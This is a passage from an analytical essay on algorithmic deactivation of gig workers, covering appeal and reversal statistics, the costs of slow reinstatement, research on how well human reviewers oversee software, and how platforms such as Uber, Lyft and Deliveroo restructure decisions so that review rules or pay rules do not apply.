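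Seattle's ordinance for other app workers has produced much smaller numbers. Between January 2025 and March 2026, 249 workers asked the city about it. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards says its staff helped more than 30 regain their accounts and made companies repeat the deactivation process in more than 20 cases. Australia's Fair Work Commission may eventually provide better evidence on individual cases, since it publishes its reasons and readers can see whether a worker lost because the accusation was true or because the claim was late.

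### From reversals to an error rate

The success figures range from 5 to 90 percent largely because each uses a different group of workers.

| Place | Outcome | Group of workers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Nearly half cleared | 40 deactivated survey respondents | Human Rights Watch |
| California | 10 percent won an appeal | Deactivated survey respondents, on each app | Rideshare Drivers United |
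| New York City | 5 percent back on the app | 154 surveyed Uber drivers who had appealed | Khafagy |
| New York City | 90 percent reinstated | Drivers whose cases the Guild opened | Khafagy |
| Seattle | About 80 percent reactivated | Drivers whom the union assisted | Yoon-Hendricks |

Even a complete appeal record would leave the software's error rate uncertain. Suppose a platform deactivates 1,000 drivers, 200 appeal, and reviewers reverse 100 of the decisions, for a reversal rate of 50 percent. Even if the reviewers decided every appeal correctly, nobody has checked the other 800 deactivations. The software's error rate could be anywhere from 10 percent, if all 800 were right, to 90 percent, if all 800 were wrong.

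The true rate depends on why those 800 drivers did not appeal. If most of them knew they had cheated and so had little reason to try, the rate is nearer 10 percent. It is higher if many found different work, misunderstood the notice or, like many of the Californians, never learned how to appeal.

A platform could narrow the range by having careful reviewers check a random 100 of the 800 files. If they found 20 mistakes, the best estimate would be 160 mistakes among the unappealed cases and 260 overall, an error rate of 26 percent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the rate would probably lie between 20 and 32 percent. The audit would cost €750 at the earlier estimate of €7.50 for a 15-minute check. But the reviewers might need to call the drivers, because a file like Nadia's would not include the roadworks.

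A defender of the normal-technology view can therefore cite thousands of reinstated drivers as good evidence that people have real authority over the software. A critic can reply that the original decisions are poor and that most drivers deactivated in error never appeal. Both can be right, since in the example the reviewers make no mistakes, yet the software may have wrongly deactivated 900 people.

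Trends over time would help show whether appeals lead companies to make fewer bad decisions or only correct them afterwards. If a company learns from its reversals, the same mistakes should become rarer, including for drivers who never appeal. The Seattle figures do not show such a trend. The union expected a rush of old cases in the summer of 2021, but demand stayed high through the autumn, and the companies gave less information about their reasons over time. The critic has the better case on paperwork and background checks, because these mistakes are usually easy to confirm and a competent internal review should have corrected most of them before a union lawyer got involved.

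### The price of a slow correction

The median driver who regained an account in the University of Washington study waited 111 days. At €900 a week, Nadia would lose about €14,300 in that time. Even a high reversal rate does little to protect someone who has missed 16 weeks of car payments.

Washington State lets drivers recover lost earnings. The usual formula multiplies the driver's average daily earnings over the 12 weeks before the deactivation by the number of days locked out, then adds 12 percent interest. If Nadia earned €10,800 in those 12 weeks, or 84 days, her daily average would be about €129. Seattle's original rules also set a fallback of $200 a day when the company did not supply or accept the earnings records.

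The arithmetic is simple, but drivers locked out of an app often cannot open their earnings records. Union staff photographed weeks of statements on drivers' phones, and their colleagues copied the numbers into spreadsheets. FareShare, a tool Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built with the union, uses the driver's login to collect trip data and produces a report for arbitration. It could cut data collection from about 25 minutes to 2.5, and the calculation from two or three hours to about two minutes. In a three-month trial from the end of December 2024, 122 users linked 178 Uber and Lyft accounts, but data from 35 of the accounts failed to transfer. Uber's automatic security emails also made some drivers fear they might lose access again.

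By late 2024 the union had obtained more than $3.5 million for drivers, about $2,500 for each of the 1,400 it had helped reactivate. At $200 a day, that would cover less than two weeks of earnings. The average is a rough guide, because some drivers were reactivated without payment, others were paid without being reactivated, and many earn less than $200 a day. Still, it suggests that compensation has been well below the income drivers lost.

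Full compensation could restrain automation more than the appeal itself. A wrongful 111-day lockout at $200 a day would cost the platform $22,200 before interest, while a human check at the start would cost a few dollars. A company that expected to pay that much would have a strong reason to examine the file before closing the account. Average compensation of $2,500 per reactivated driver creates a much weaker incentive, though it is still more than one review would cost.

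### Passenger safety and the case for speed

The platforms' best argument for fast deactivation is that a passenger shares a closed car with a stranger. If a passenger reports an assault, the company may have only the passenger's word, and the accused driver could pick up someone else within minutes. Uber told Khafagy that it restricts accounts as a last resort to keep everyone safe, and that its permanent deactivations in New York were largely due to fraud and safety incidents. Lyft said that unnecessary deactivations hurt its own business. Lyft therefore has a reason to avoid mistakes, but a weaker one when plenty of other drivers are available.

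The danger is real, but only some of the appeals involve it. About 44 percent of the cases in the University of Washington study concerned passenger or vehicle safety, including reckless driving and refusing a passenger with a service animal. In the union's 2021 records, 3.2 percent of cases involved an allegation of serious sexual or violent misconduct. These shares are weak evidence about deactivations overall, since drivers accused of violence may be less likely to ask a union for help. Uber also points out that regulations oblige it to suspend drivers whose documents are not in order, so the law can require speed even when nobody is in danger.

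Suppose passengers accuse ten drivers of assault and one is guilty. If the platform suspends all ten and a person resolves the cases within a day, the nine innocent drivers lose about €1,160 in total at Nadia's rate of pay. Most people would accept that cost to keep one attacker away from passengers. If the review takes 111 days, the nine lose more than €128,000. Passenger safety justifies suspending the drivers immediately, but it doesn't justify the long wait for a review.

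Anwar Abdella had driven for Uber for nearly ten years when he stopped for a passenger who was vomiting. While he photographed the damage to his car, the two women he was driving attacked him. The police soon dropped the case after finding that he was not at fault, but Uber had already deactivated him. Getting his account restored took about 11 months and the union's help, according to Yoon-Hendricks.

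Reversal figures also do not show how many drivers were reinstated by mistake. A reviewer may reinstate a driver because the evidence is thin, and some of those drivers will have done what the passenger reported. Appeal services count the drivers they return to work, but their published totals do not include later complaints against those drivers. A platform could fairly object that a reinstatement does not prove the accusation was false.

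### No comparison from before the laws

None of these surveys or appeal records compares deactivations before and after a law took effect. The University of Washington study, *Deactivation with and without Representation*, evaluates Seattle's ordinance from the day it began until January 2023, so it cannot show whether the ordinance led Uber and Lyft to deactivate fewer drivers, or how many of the reactivated drivers would have regained their accounts without the law.

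Comparing the number of deactivations before and after the ordinance took effect would also mislead. Many Seattle drivers stopped working during the pandemic and lost access when they tried to return, often because their documents were out of date and the county's permit office had fallen behind. Deactivations could therefore have risen in 2021 even if the ordinance made the companies more careful. A sound comparison would follow Seattle and a similar city without such a law for several years, and count paperwork suspensions separately from those for complaints and fraud. Colorado's 2024 law requires platforms to report deactivations periodically, which should provide the data from after the law for such a comparison there. The data from before it would have to come from the companies' own records.

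## How much human reviewers can do

Some drivers in Seattle and Chicago regained their accounts only after a union or a reporter intervened. A law can require the platform's own staff to review such cases, but the review protects a driver only if the reviewer can disagree with the software.

### What a reviewer needs

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, invited comments on *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft about what reviewers need to intervene meaningfully. One condition is enough time. The draft sets no minimum, because the right amount depends on what is at stake, but it warns that daily quotas and commercial targets can keep reviewers from taking the time they need.

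Reviewers also need to see the evidence behind a flag in a form they can understand. A risk score of 0.5 means little without an explanation, and a score displayed in red can suggest fraud before the reviewer has read anything else. The contractor who answered Nadia had little information beyond a score.

The worker often has evidence that the reviewer lacks. In one of the draft's examples, software marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a human reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist appointment that day. The roadworks were not in Nadia's file, so her reviewer would have had to ask her about the delay. The authority accepts that contacting the person is sometimes necessary, but adds that people may find such questions unpleasant.

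A reviewer who spots a mistake must be able to correct it. The draft describes a manager who sees at once that an alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never learned how to change anything in the system. The employer also must not punish people, even informally, for overruling the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that overriding can hurt a reviewer's career when an employer measures throughput, since a reviewer who stops to investigate closes fewer cases.

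Reviewers at Polish job centers had the authority but not the other conditions. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into categories, and advisers could override it. According to their handbook, the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned some of them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. They rarely overrode the algorithm, according to the Dutch draft. Fear was probably not the only reason. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use data, also blamed heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*.

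The Dutch authority published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the guidance calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override, and monitoring of how often reviewers use that authority. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organizations had asked during the consultation whether the guidance would be binding. The authority's announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents the guidance as practical help. A platform that ignores it would therefore break Article 22 only if its human involvement was not meaningful.

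The case behind Uber's €825 million fine involved no reviewers whose time or authority the regulator could have assessed. PPC Land therefore seems to overstate the connection when it treats the fine as enforcement of this guidance.

### What platforms say about their reviewers

Uber now makes broad promises about human review, although the Amsterdam appeal court found no proof that its team in Kraków had done more than symbolic work. According to Uber's *Fairness in the driver seat*, a real person evaluates every appeal, and drivers can upload video, photos and documents. In its February 2026 policy for Colorado, Uber (2026) says drivers should be able to request a review of a removal if it lasts more than seven days and they cannot resolve it themselves, except in the most serious cases. Nadia's eight-day suspension would qualify unless Uber counted suspected fraud among the exceptions.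 A suspension of exactly seven days would not qualify, though it would cost her €900.

Lyft says its safety team contacts the complainant and any witnesses, and reviews route data and messages between the driver and rider. Wishnia reports that another member of the team reviews the evidence if the driver appeals. Lyft argues that complainants should not have to testify at a hearing. This reasonably protects someone who has reported an assault, but it means the second reviewer works mainly from what the first one collected.

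A platform can promise that a person will look at a case without specifying how many minutes that person has, whether they work for the platform or a contractor, or whether they follow a script and have to close a set number of cases a day. A court would need these facts to tell a real review from a formality. The platforms have them, and a regulator can demand them.

How much a reviewer can do also depends on what the platform told the driver at the start. On the Indian apps that Kumar and Narayanan studied, workers got a one-line notice of a "policy violation" with no evidence, and had to tap through several screens to find the appeal. Kumar and Narayanan propose a notice that cites the exact rule, shows time-stamped evidence and gives a date for the decision. This would help the reviewer as well as the worker. Nadia's notice mentioned only "irregular activity", so she had no reason to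 write to support about a closed street.

In Washington State, field representatives from the drivers' union interview the driver and investigate the deactivation before the appeal, according to Nagaraj Rao and colleagues. Drivers with the union's help may have done so well partly because the company's reviewer received a prepared case instead of just a complaint.

It is unclear whether language models now decide appeals or draft the outcomes. Uber promises that automated systems never evaluate an appeal "alone", but a model could still summarize the file, suggest a result and write the reply, as long as a person also looked at it. Drivers suing Uber in California describe brief automated messages and chatbot loops when they tried to contest a deactivation, according to Hoodline (2026), citing CalMatters. One of them, Devins Baker, had completed about 18,000 trips with a rating of 4.96 and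 says there was no meaningful chance to appeal. These are allegations, and a chatbot that answers drivers' messages may have no part in deciding their appeals.

Even people inside a company can give different accounts of what the software did. Support staff told the Chicago driver that an AI system had flagged her license, while Uber told ABC7 Chicago that the mistake was not "AI".

A model that drafted outcomes from the same trip records as the fraud software would have just as little information about the roadworks. If a platform did use one, its reviewers would see the two programs agree and could mistake that for independent confirmation.

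### Ten minutes or an hour

Suppose a platform's software flags 10,000 drivers a month, and a full-time reviewer works 160 hours a month. The time allowed for each file determines how many reviewers the platform needs. The costs below use the earlier rate of €30 an hour.

| Review of 10,000 flags a month | Hours | Full-time reviewers | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes each | 1,667 | about 10 | €50,000 |
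| 10 minutes for 8,000, one hour for 2,000 | 3,333 | about 21 | €100,000 |
| One hour each | 10,000 | about 63 | €300,000 |
| One hour each by two reviewers | 20,000 | 125 | €600,000 |

At ten minutes per file, a reviewer gets through 48 files in an eight-hour day. Ten minutes is enough to read an expiry date on a license or compare a fare with a route, but not to call Nadia, wait for her to call back and look up the street. A reviewer who spent an hour on her case would finish the day five files behind a colleague who spent ten minutes on every file.

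The second row shows how a sensible platform might review cases, with ten minutes for simple ones and an hour for disputed ones. The weak point is the sorting, because Nadia's three cancellations look like a simple case and will probably get only ten minutes unless the platform asks her about them before it sorts the files.

A platform that wanted an hour per file but hired only ten reviewers would finish 1,600 files a month and leave 8,400. After one month, the backlog would already be more than five months of work. The platform could hire more people, spend less time on each file or set the software to flag fewer drivers. Flagging fewer drivers would slow automation in the way the normal-technology view expects, because the supply of reviewers would limit how many drivers the software could act against. But this would happen only if somebody enforced the hour. Otherwise, the platform could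 spend ten minutes on each file, which would be much cheaper and would let the software continue at nearly full speed.

Flagging fewer drivers does not necessarily make each file easier to review. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied whether people can catch false matches, where face recognition software treats two different people as the same person. Untrained reviewers could catch such errors, but stricter settings made the remaining errors harder to detect. Reviewers' performance also varied between algorithms with similar error rates, so a platform cannot infer how well its reviewers will do from its software's error rate. The experiment is only a partial guide to platforms' selfie checks, because a courier such as Mr Manjang loses work through the opposite mistake, when the software fails to recognize the right person.

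### Experiments on people overseeing algorithms

Narayanan and Kapoor expect human approval to become a formality. Experiments have found that people sometimes defer to software far too much, but sometimes ignore it when it is right.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a large experiment on hiring and lending that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They then trained software to predict who had done well, using details such as age, income and an interview score. One version also used gender and nationality, and it favored men and Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

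Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third the discriminatory one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Even when the software graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, little more than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software. Those who had it earned no more than those who didn't, so overriding it did not improve their decisions. The professionals also followed the discriminatory version as readily as the fair one. They had tended to favor women without AI, but their choices went against women and Italians when they used the discriminatory version.

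Unlike reviewers who rubber-stamp decisions, the professionals often disagreed with the software, but they still let its bias through. So even if a platform reported that its reviewers overrule a large share of flags, that would not prove they overrule the right ones.

The result may make the software look better than it was. The software had learned from the same group of 528 people, and Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that, without a separate test set, they may have overestimated how well it would work on others. The professionals were also given only the details the software was given, so they couldn't add information it lacked, which is the most useful thing a human reviewer can contribute.

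Interviews with 13 participants afterwards suggest that they saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases.

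Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much more deference. They had 528 people choose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men for 16 jobs, with advice from simulated language models with different degrees of racial bias. With no AI or a neutral one, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With biased advice, they chose the candidates the AI favored up to 90 percent of the time, a figure that *BiasLab* (2026) cites.

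The two experiments differ in several ways, any of which might explain the gap. One likely reason is that Wilson and colleagues' participants were choosing between equally qualified candidates, so they had no particular reason to disagree with the advice. Each choice was defensible, and the bias was visible only across many choices. A deactivation reviewer who sees one file at a time has the same difficulty. If the software flags immigrant drivers too often, each file may still look plausible, and only someone who examines thousands of them together will see the problem.

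Judges offer evidence from real decisions. In many American courts, a score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit a crime before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, reports one study in which judges followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time. Other studies also found frequent overrides, and in one of them a subset of judges did better than the algorithm. Good human oversight is possible, but it may depend heavily on who does it. The review also reports that race helped predict when judges departed from algorithmic advice in sentencing, with longer sentences for Black defendants, so some overrides probably added bias.

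The review also describes a 2019 laboratory experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen on predictions about defendants. People who saw an algorithm's recommendation predicted more accurately than people who did not. But they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green later argued that laws should stop relying on this kind of human check. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can buy a bad system, assign an employee to oversee it and tell the public that a human is in charge. When the system harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee.

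He also points out that when rules restrict only fully automated decisions, an agency can escape them by adding a superficial human step. Uber's uncontested description of its review team let it avoid such a rule in much the same way in the Amsterdam ruling of March 2021.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any human check it proposes works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval. This fits a welfare office better than a ride-hailing company, because companies do not normally ask the public to approve their software. For platforms, the closest European equivalent is the Platform Work Directive's regular evaluation with workers' representatives, but that happens after the system is already in use.

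One could reply that Green's evidence does not justify giving up on reviewers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed and argues that researchers should work out what makes human oversight effective, because lawmakers keep requiring it. The judges who beat the algorithm support this reply, as do the many Seattle drivers who regained their accounts after people re-examined their cases. Green could answer that a law cannot assume the best reviewers, and that a rule that works only under good conditions should require those conditions.

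Another reply is that human involvement has purposes besides accuracy. Somebody should be answerable when a platform ends a person's income, and a driver should be able to explain the circumstances to someone who can understand them. This seems right, but an outsourced reviewer with ten minutes and a score is a poor choice of person to hold answerable, and Green worries that the blame will fall on exactly such reviewers. The Dutch draft partly agrees with him, saying that responsibility must stay with the organization and that a careful human check cannot make up for a decision that was unethical from the start.

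Green's objection, like Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of rubber-stamping, applies more strongly to prior human decisions than to human review at the worker's request. So the experiments give the most reason to doubt the form of human involvement that, on paper, restrains automation most.

### From experiments to deactivation

Platform reviewers may do better than the people in these experiments, who had to predict how a stranger would perform or choose between similar résumés. A reviewer of a deactivation often has to establish a past fact, such as whether a license was valid or a street was closed, and can check it. The software in deactivation cases may also be simple. According to the Dutch draft, meaningful intervention is generally easier to organize for software that follows fixed rules than for machine learning, because a person can trace how the rules led to the result.

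Other differences point the opposite way. The Joint Research Centre paid its participants for choosing well, whereas a platform may reward its reviewers for finishing quickly. Participants made 12 choices, but a reviewer may make 48 in a day. The interviews suggest that reviewers will tend to take their employer's side, and the platform is the employer or the client in every dispute. No participant in the experiments risked their job by disagreeing, so the Polish job centers may be the better guide to a company that records each override.

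It would therefore be wrong to predict from these percentages that reviewers in Kraków will reject 45 percent of flags, or approve 90 percent. But it seems likely that there, too, adding a human reviewer does not reliably correct the software's mistakes, and that the share of flags a reviewer rejects is a poor measure of how well they review.

A platform could measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch by slipping deliberately wrong results into their work, as the Dutch draft suggests. Suppose it adds 100 files of drivers it knows to be innocent to a month's 10,000 flags, and the reviewers clear only 30 of them. They are missing 70 percent of mistakes of that kind. At ten minutes a file, the test takes about 17 hours and costs €500. It would have to include cases like Nadia's, in which the file looks bad and only the driver can explain it, because a test made up of typing errors would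 make reviewers look better than they are. The draft warns that monitoring can also make reviewers more timid, so the platform should use the results to evaluate its process before its staff. A regulator would probably have to ask for the results, because a platform has little reason to publish a bad score.

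## How platforms change decisions so that review rules do not apply

Even an excellent reviewer can help only the workers whose cases the law sends for review. A review rule may cover only decisions that software makes alone, only suspensions and dismissals, only blocks over a minimum length, or only people who work directly for a platform. A company can redesign a decision to fall outside one of these limits, and the worker may still lose just as much income.

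However, many practices that the review rules do not cover are older than the rules or have ordinary commercial reasons. Calling a practice a response to a law requires some evidence that the law caused it, such as the timing, the company's own explanation or a legal formula that made the change profitable. The clearest case in gig work came in 2024, when Uber and Lyft locked New York drivers out of their apps in response to a minimum pay law that had nothing to do with human review.

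### A person who approves everything

The cheapest way for a platform to avoid a ban on "solely automated" decisions is to have an employee approve each one. Approving 10,000 flags a month at ten seconds each would take one employee 28 hours and cost about €830, compared with €50,000 for ten-minute reviews.

Uber's review team in Kraków is the closest documented case of a platform changing its decisions so that review rules do not apply. An Amsterdam court accepted the team's review as sufficient in 2021, but a higher court there did not in 2023. Without evidence of why Uber set up the team, the case does not prove evasion.

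The European Union's Platform Work Directive removes much of the benefit platforms get from a nominal approver, because they must explain and review a decision even when a person made it with the software's help. But the directive does not define how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. Member states may go further, so a national law could require platforms to record what the approver opened and for how long. Without such a record, a worker would struggle to prove that the approver spent only ten seconds on the decision.

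### Less work on an open account

A platform can also leave the account open and give the worker fewer or worse jobs. Deliveroo's Italian riders used to book their shifts at the start of the week through a system called Self-Service Booking, which opened to different groups of riders at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00 (Fava, *L’ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell’algoritmo*, 2021). Riders with the highest scores for "reliability" and "participation" chose first, according to IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020).

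A rider who canceled less than 24 hours before a shift lost points. Suppose a rider in the 11:00 group wakes up with a fever on Friday and cancels that evening's shift. The following week, the rider may have to wait until 17:00 to book, by which time other riders have had six hours to take the best shifts. The rider has to work reliably to rebuild the score, but now has fewer shifts to choose from. The account stays open, so the rider has no suspension to appeal.

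Three unions sued Deliveroo in December 2019, and at the end of December 2020 the Bologna court ruled that the company's system for ranking riders was discriminatory. The system treated every absence alike, so riders who were ill or on strike dropped in the ranking just like those who missed work for no good reason. According to the employers' organization IOE, the court could not examine the algorithm itself, so it based its finding on the booking rules, incentives and penalties.

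Human review would have done little for these riders, because a careful reviewer would have confirmed that the sick rider canceled late and that the software deducted the right number of points. The fault lay in the scoring rule, and discrimination law let the unions challenge it for everyone without identifying a decision about any one rider. Review rules happened not to cover the ranking, but nothing suggests that Deliveroo ranked its riders to avoid a law on deactivation. A delivery company has an obvious interest in rewarding people who turn up.

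On online marketplaces, the loss of work can be even harder to see. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers who stay on Taskrabbit and Upwork for months while client invitations gradually stop coming. Taskrabbit tells workers that whether they appear in a client's search depends on their availability, location and prices and on "business factors". Upwork's Job Success Score affects a freelancer's place in the search results and chance of winning projects. Wang cites 2019 research by Alex Wood and colleagues, who found that such systems steered work away from lower-rated freelancers and sometimes threatened their livelihoods while their accounts stayed open. This research predates the directive by five years, so the platforms studied cannot have been responding to it.

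A freelancer can lose work without the platform having done anything. Clients may want something different, demand may have fallen, or the freelancer may have changed a profile or price. Wang also cites a 2026 survey of 3,830 platform workers in 15 EU countries, of whom 43 percent faced a mix of surveillance, competitive incentives and limited freedom over their work. But the survey used a convenience sample and did not measure how a change in ranking affects income. The evidence shows that ranking can take work away from people, but not how often they lose as much as they would from a suspension.

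If Nadia's app offered her 30 percent less work for a year, she would lose about €14,000. That is roughly what she would lose if she were deactivated for 111 days, the median wait among reinstated drivers in the University of Washington study.

The directive covers part of this. It requires a human decision for measures as harmful as a suspension, so a penalty that removed most of someone's work should need one. But it doesn't specify how much work a person must lose, or for how long, and nobody expects a person to approve every search result. Platforms will argue that their ranking is never a restriction, and courts will have to decide when ordinary ranking becomes one.

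A worker would also have to find the decision first. Wang proposes records that link each change in ranking or eligibility to a date, a job category and the work available at the time, so that a reviewer could separate the software's effect from that of a quiet month. The directive does not require platforms to keep such records for each worker, but it gives workers the right to take their ratings and reviews to another platform free of charge. That right would have helped Nadia when she had to start again on a rival app, though the directive does not require the rival to give her old ratings any weight.

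### Blocks too short to count

New York City's law on ride-hailing drivers counts a block as a deactivation only after 72 continuous hours, or once separate blocks total 168 hours within a year. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026), shorter blocks let a company investigate suspected danger or fraud at once. This is a sensible reason for a threshold, but drivers still lose work during shorter blocks. Israel Acevado told the city council that Uber had blocked him for 48 hours over a false accusation, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Israel Acevado, Taxi Driver, on Driver Deactivation* (2024). The new law would not have treated that block as a deactivation.

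Acevado testified before the council passed the law, so Uber can't have chosen 48 hours to stay under the law's threshold. Platforms have had little reason to shorten their blocks since then, because the city still cannot enforce the law.

A yearly limit of 168 hours, exactly one week, would close most of the gap for continuous blocks. A company that blocked Nadia around the clock could cost her at most about €900 a year before the rule applied. But the limit counts every blocked hour, whether or not she would have been working. A company could block her for three hours every Friday evening and stay under the limit, at 156 hours a year. If she usually made €30 an hour at that time, she would lose almost €4,700.

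How a company labels a case can matter as much as how long the block lasts. The law's exceptions to advance notice include "a pattern of repeated fraudulent behavior", and the proposed rules define imminent danger broadly enough to include financial harm. A platform that classed Nadia's three cancellations as repeated fraud could close her account before giving its reasons, which it would have to send within five days. She could still challenge the closure, but she would have no income in the meantime. New York State Senate's *A. 10101*, a bill with the same time thresholds, would delay back pay for 15 days when a company alleged egregious misconduct but could not substantiate it. For Nadia that would be about €1,930, which gives the company a small reason to choose the more serious label.

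Article 10 of the EU directive sets no minimum duration for suspensions, so a person must decide on a two-hour suspension just as on a permanent one. In countries that transpose the article faithfully, platforms will therefore be unable to avoid this rule by shortening suspensions. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, still applies only to decisions with a significant effect.

### The New York lockouts

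New York has set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers since 2019. To compensate drivers for waiting time, the city divides the basic rates per mile and per minute by the utilization rate, the share of drivers' logged-in time spent carrying passengers. At a utilization rate of 50 percent, a trip worth $20 at the basic rates pays $40. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains that the formula was supposed to discourage the companies from signing up more drivers than they could keep busy.

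The old rule also had a sharp threshold. If the industry's actual utilization was at least 53 percent, the formula used 58 percent for the following year; otherwise it used the actual figure. A drop from 53 to 52 percent would therefore raise the companies' cost for a $20 trip from $34.48 to $38.46, and every minimum-pay trip would cost them almost 12 percent more for a year.

Locking out idle drivers is a quick way for the companies to stay above the threshold. Suppose drivers log in for two million hours and carry passengers for one million of them, a utilization rate of 50 percent. If the companies lock idle drivers out for 115,000 of those hours, the rate rises above 53 percent with no additional rides.

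The commission says the companies kept adding drivers and then locked drivers out at least twice, in 2019 and 2024. Uber started the second round in May 2024 and Lyft followed, according to Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance*. A Bloomberg investigation found lockouts at virtually all hours, although the companies had initially suggested that they occurred when demand was low.

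Both sides agree that the pay rule caused the lockouts. In Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working*, Bhairavi Desai of the New York Taxi Workers Alliance accuses the companies of gaming the rule to pay drivers less, while the companies say its structure forced them to act. The companies are right that the threshold was badly designed, but they could have stopped recruiting, as the city had intended, and left existing drivers with more work.

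A right to human review would not have helped, because the software had made no mistake about any particular driver. A reviewer could have confirmed that a driver was idle and that the company wanted fewer idle drivers online. The city instead changed the formula, fixing the utilization rate from 2025 at 53.3 percent for time and 68.5 percent for distance. It now changes these figures only through public rulemaking, so a lockout no longer automatically lowers the next year's pay.

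The commission also requires companies to give 72 hours' notice before keeping a driver off the app for a day, and to let drivers who have logged in keep accepting trips for at least 16 hours. amNewYork reported that the commission adopted the rules on 25 June 2025, to take effect on 1 August. Each violation carries a $500 fine, so a company that locks out 1,000 drivers without notice could be fined $500,000.

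The rules have an exception for misconduct and breaches of company policy, including "excessive cancellation", which is close to what the software flagged Nadia for. A company could be tempted to use this exception by describing a lockout as discipline. The commission anticipated something like this, and companies must now report when and why each driver became unavailable, listing "supply management" separately from breaches of company rules. A sudden rise in disciplinary blocks whenever demand fell would be easy to see in that data.

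In Europe, a lockout would probably count as a restriction of the driver's account under Article 10 of the directive, so a person would have to make the decision. The article does not specify whether one manager could decide for 5,000 drivers at once. If so, the companies could have carried out the New York lockouts lawfully under that rule with a single human decision each day.

### Subcontractors and departures

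In German food delivery, it can be unclear which company must provide human review, because some apps use fleet companies that employ the riders. Lieferando, which had long employed its own riders, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 2,000 rider jobs and rely more on subcontractors, citing competition. Witzak (2026), in *A window of opportunity at risk*, calls this kind of subcontracting "systematic evasion", because the platforms pass on an employer's duties while keeping control of prices, access to work and performance measures.

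The description of who holds control is persuasive, but it does not establish a motive. Subcontracting would save a platform money even if no law required human review. Platforms have reason to avoid being employers mostly because of duties on wages, sick pay and social insurance, so workers' loss of the right to a review is more likely a side effect.

An automated block can still have serious consequences. Suppose Emre, an invented courier in Berlin, works for a fleet company that delivers for one app. The app's software flags him for suspected account sharing and blocks him on Monday. The fleet company has no other work for him and dismisses him on Friday. A manager signs the letter, so a human has ended his contract. But the manager knows only that Emre's app has stopped working, and nobody at the platform has reviewed the flag.

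Article 10 of the directive requires a human to decide on both the account and the contract, but does not specify whose employee that must be. Article 11 more clearly requires the platform to give reasons and answer a request for review. Since the platform controls the account and holds the evidence, the most sensible reading is that it owes Emre a human decision before the block and a review afterward. The fleet company owes him whatever German dismissal law requires.

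Even on that reading, Emre could win the review and still be out of work. The platform has two weeks to reply, and by then he has lost his job. The fleet company does not have to take him back if the platform reopens his account.

The European Union acknowledges in the directive's preamble that such chains blur responsibility. Article 3 therefore requires member states to give people hired through intermediaries the same protection as those who contract with the platform directly. This includes making both companies liable "where appropriate", which would let Emre claim his losses from either one. But each government decides when that is, and Germany has not yet published a draft. The directive also requires platforms to tell the authorities which intermediaries they use, and the Commission must examine the effect of intermediaries by December 2029.

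Germany's Bundesrat has suggested the simpler solution of making delivery platforms employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher support this as a ban on subcontracted labor. One company would then hold the account, the contract and the duty to review. The case against a ban is that a good fleet company gives riders a manager to call, which Nadia never had. That manager could explain Emre's side to the platform, though a small firm that depends on one app may not want to argue with the platform.

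A platform can also leave. Deliveroo announced in July 2021 that it planned to withdraw from Spain, about two weeks before a law that presumes delivery riders are employees took effect. It stopped operating there in November. The timing suggests that the law was probably a cause, but Deliveroo was also weak in Spain. The country provided less than 2 percent of its orders by value, and the company said that catching up with its rivals would take more investment than it could justify.

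The directive covers all platform work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so a company cannot escape the rules by moving its headquarters. But no directive can stop a company from leaving the market. Deliveroo's departure from Spain ended its automated management of riders there, but it also ended their income from the app.

### Concessions and what they cost

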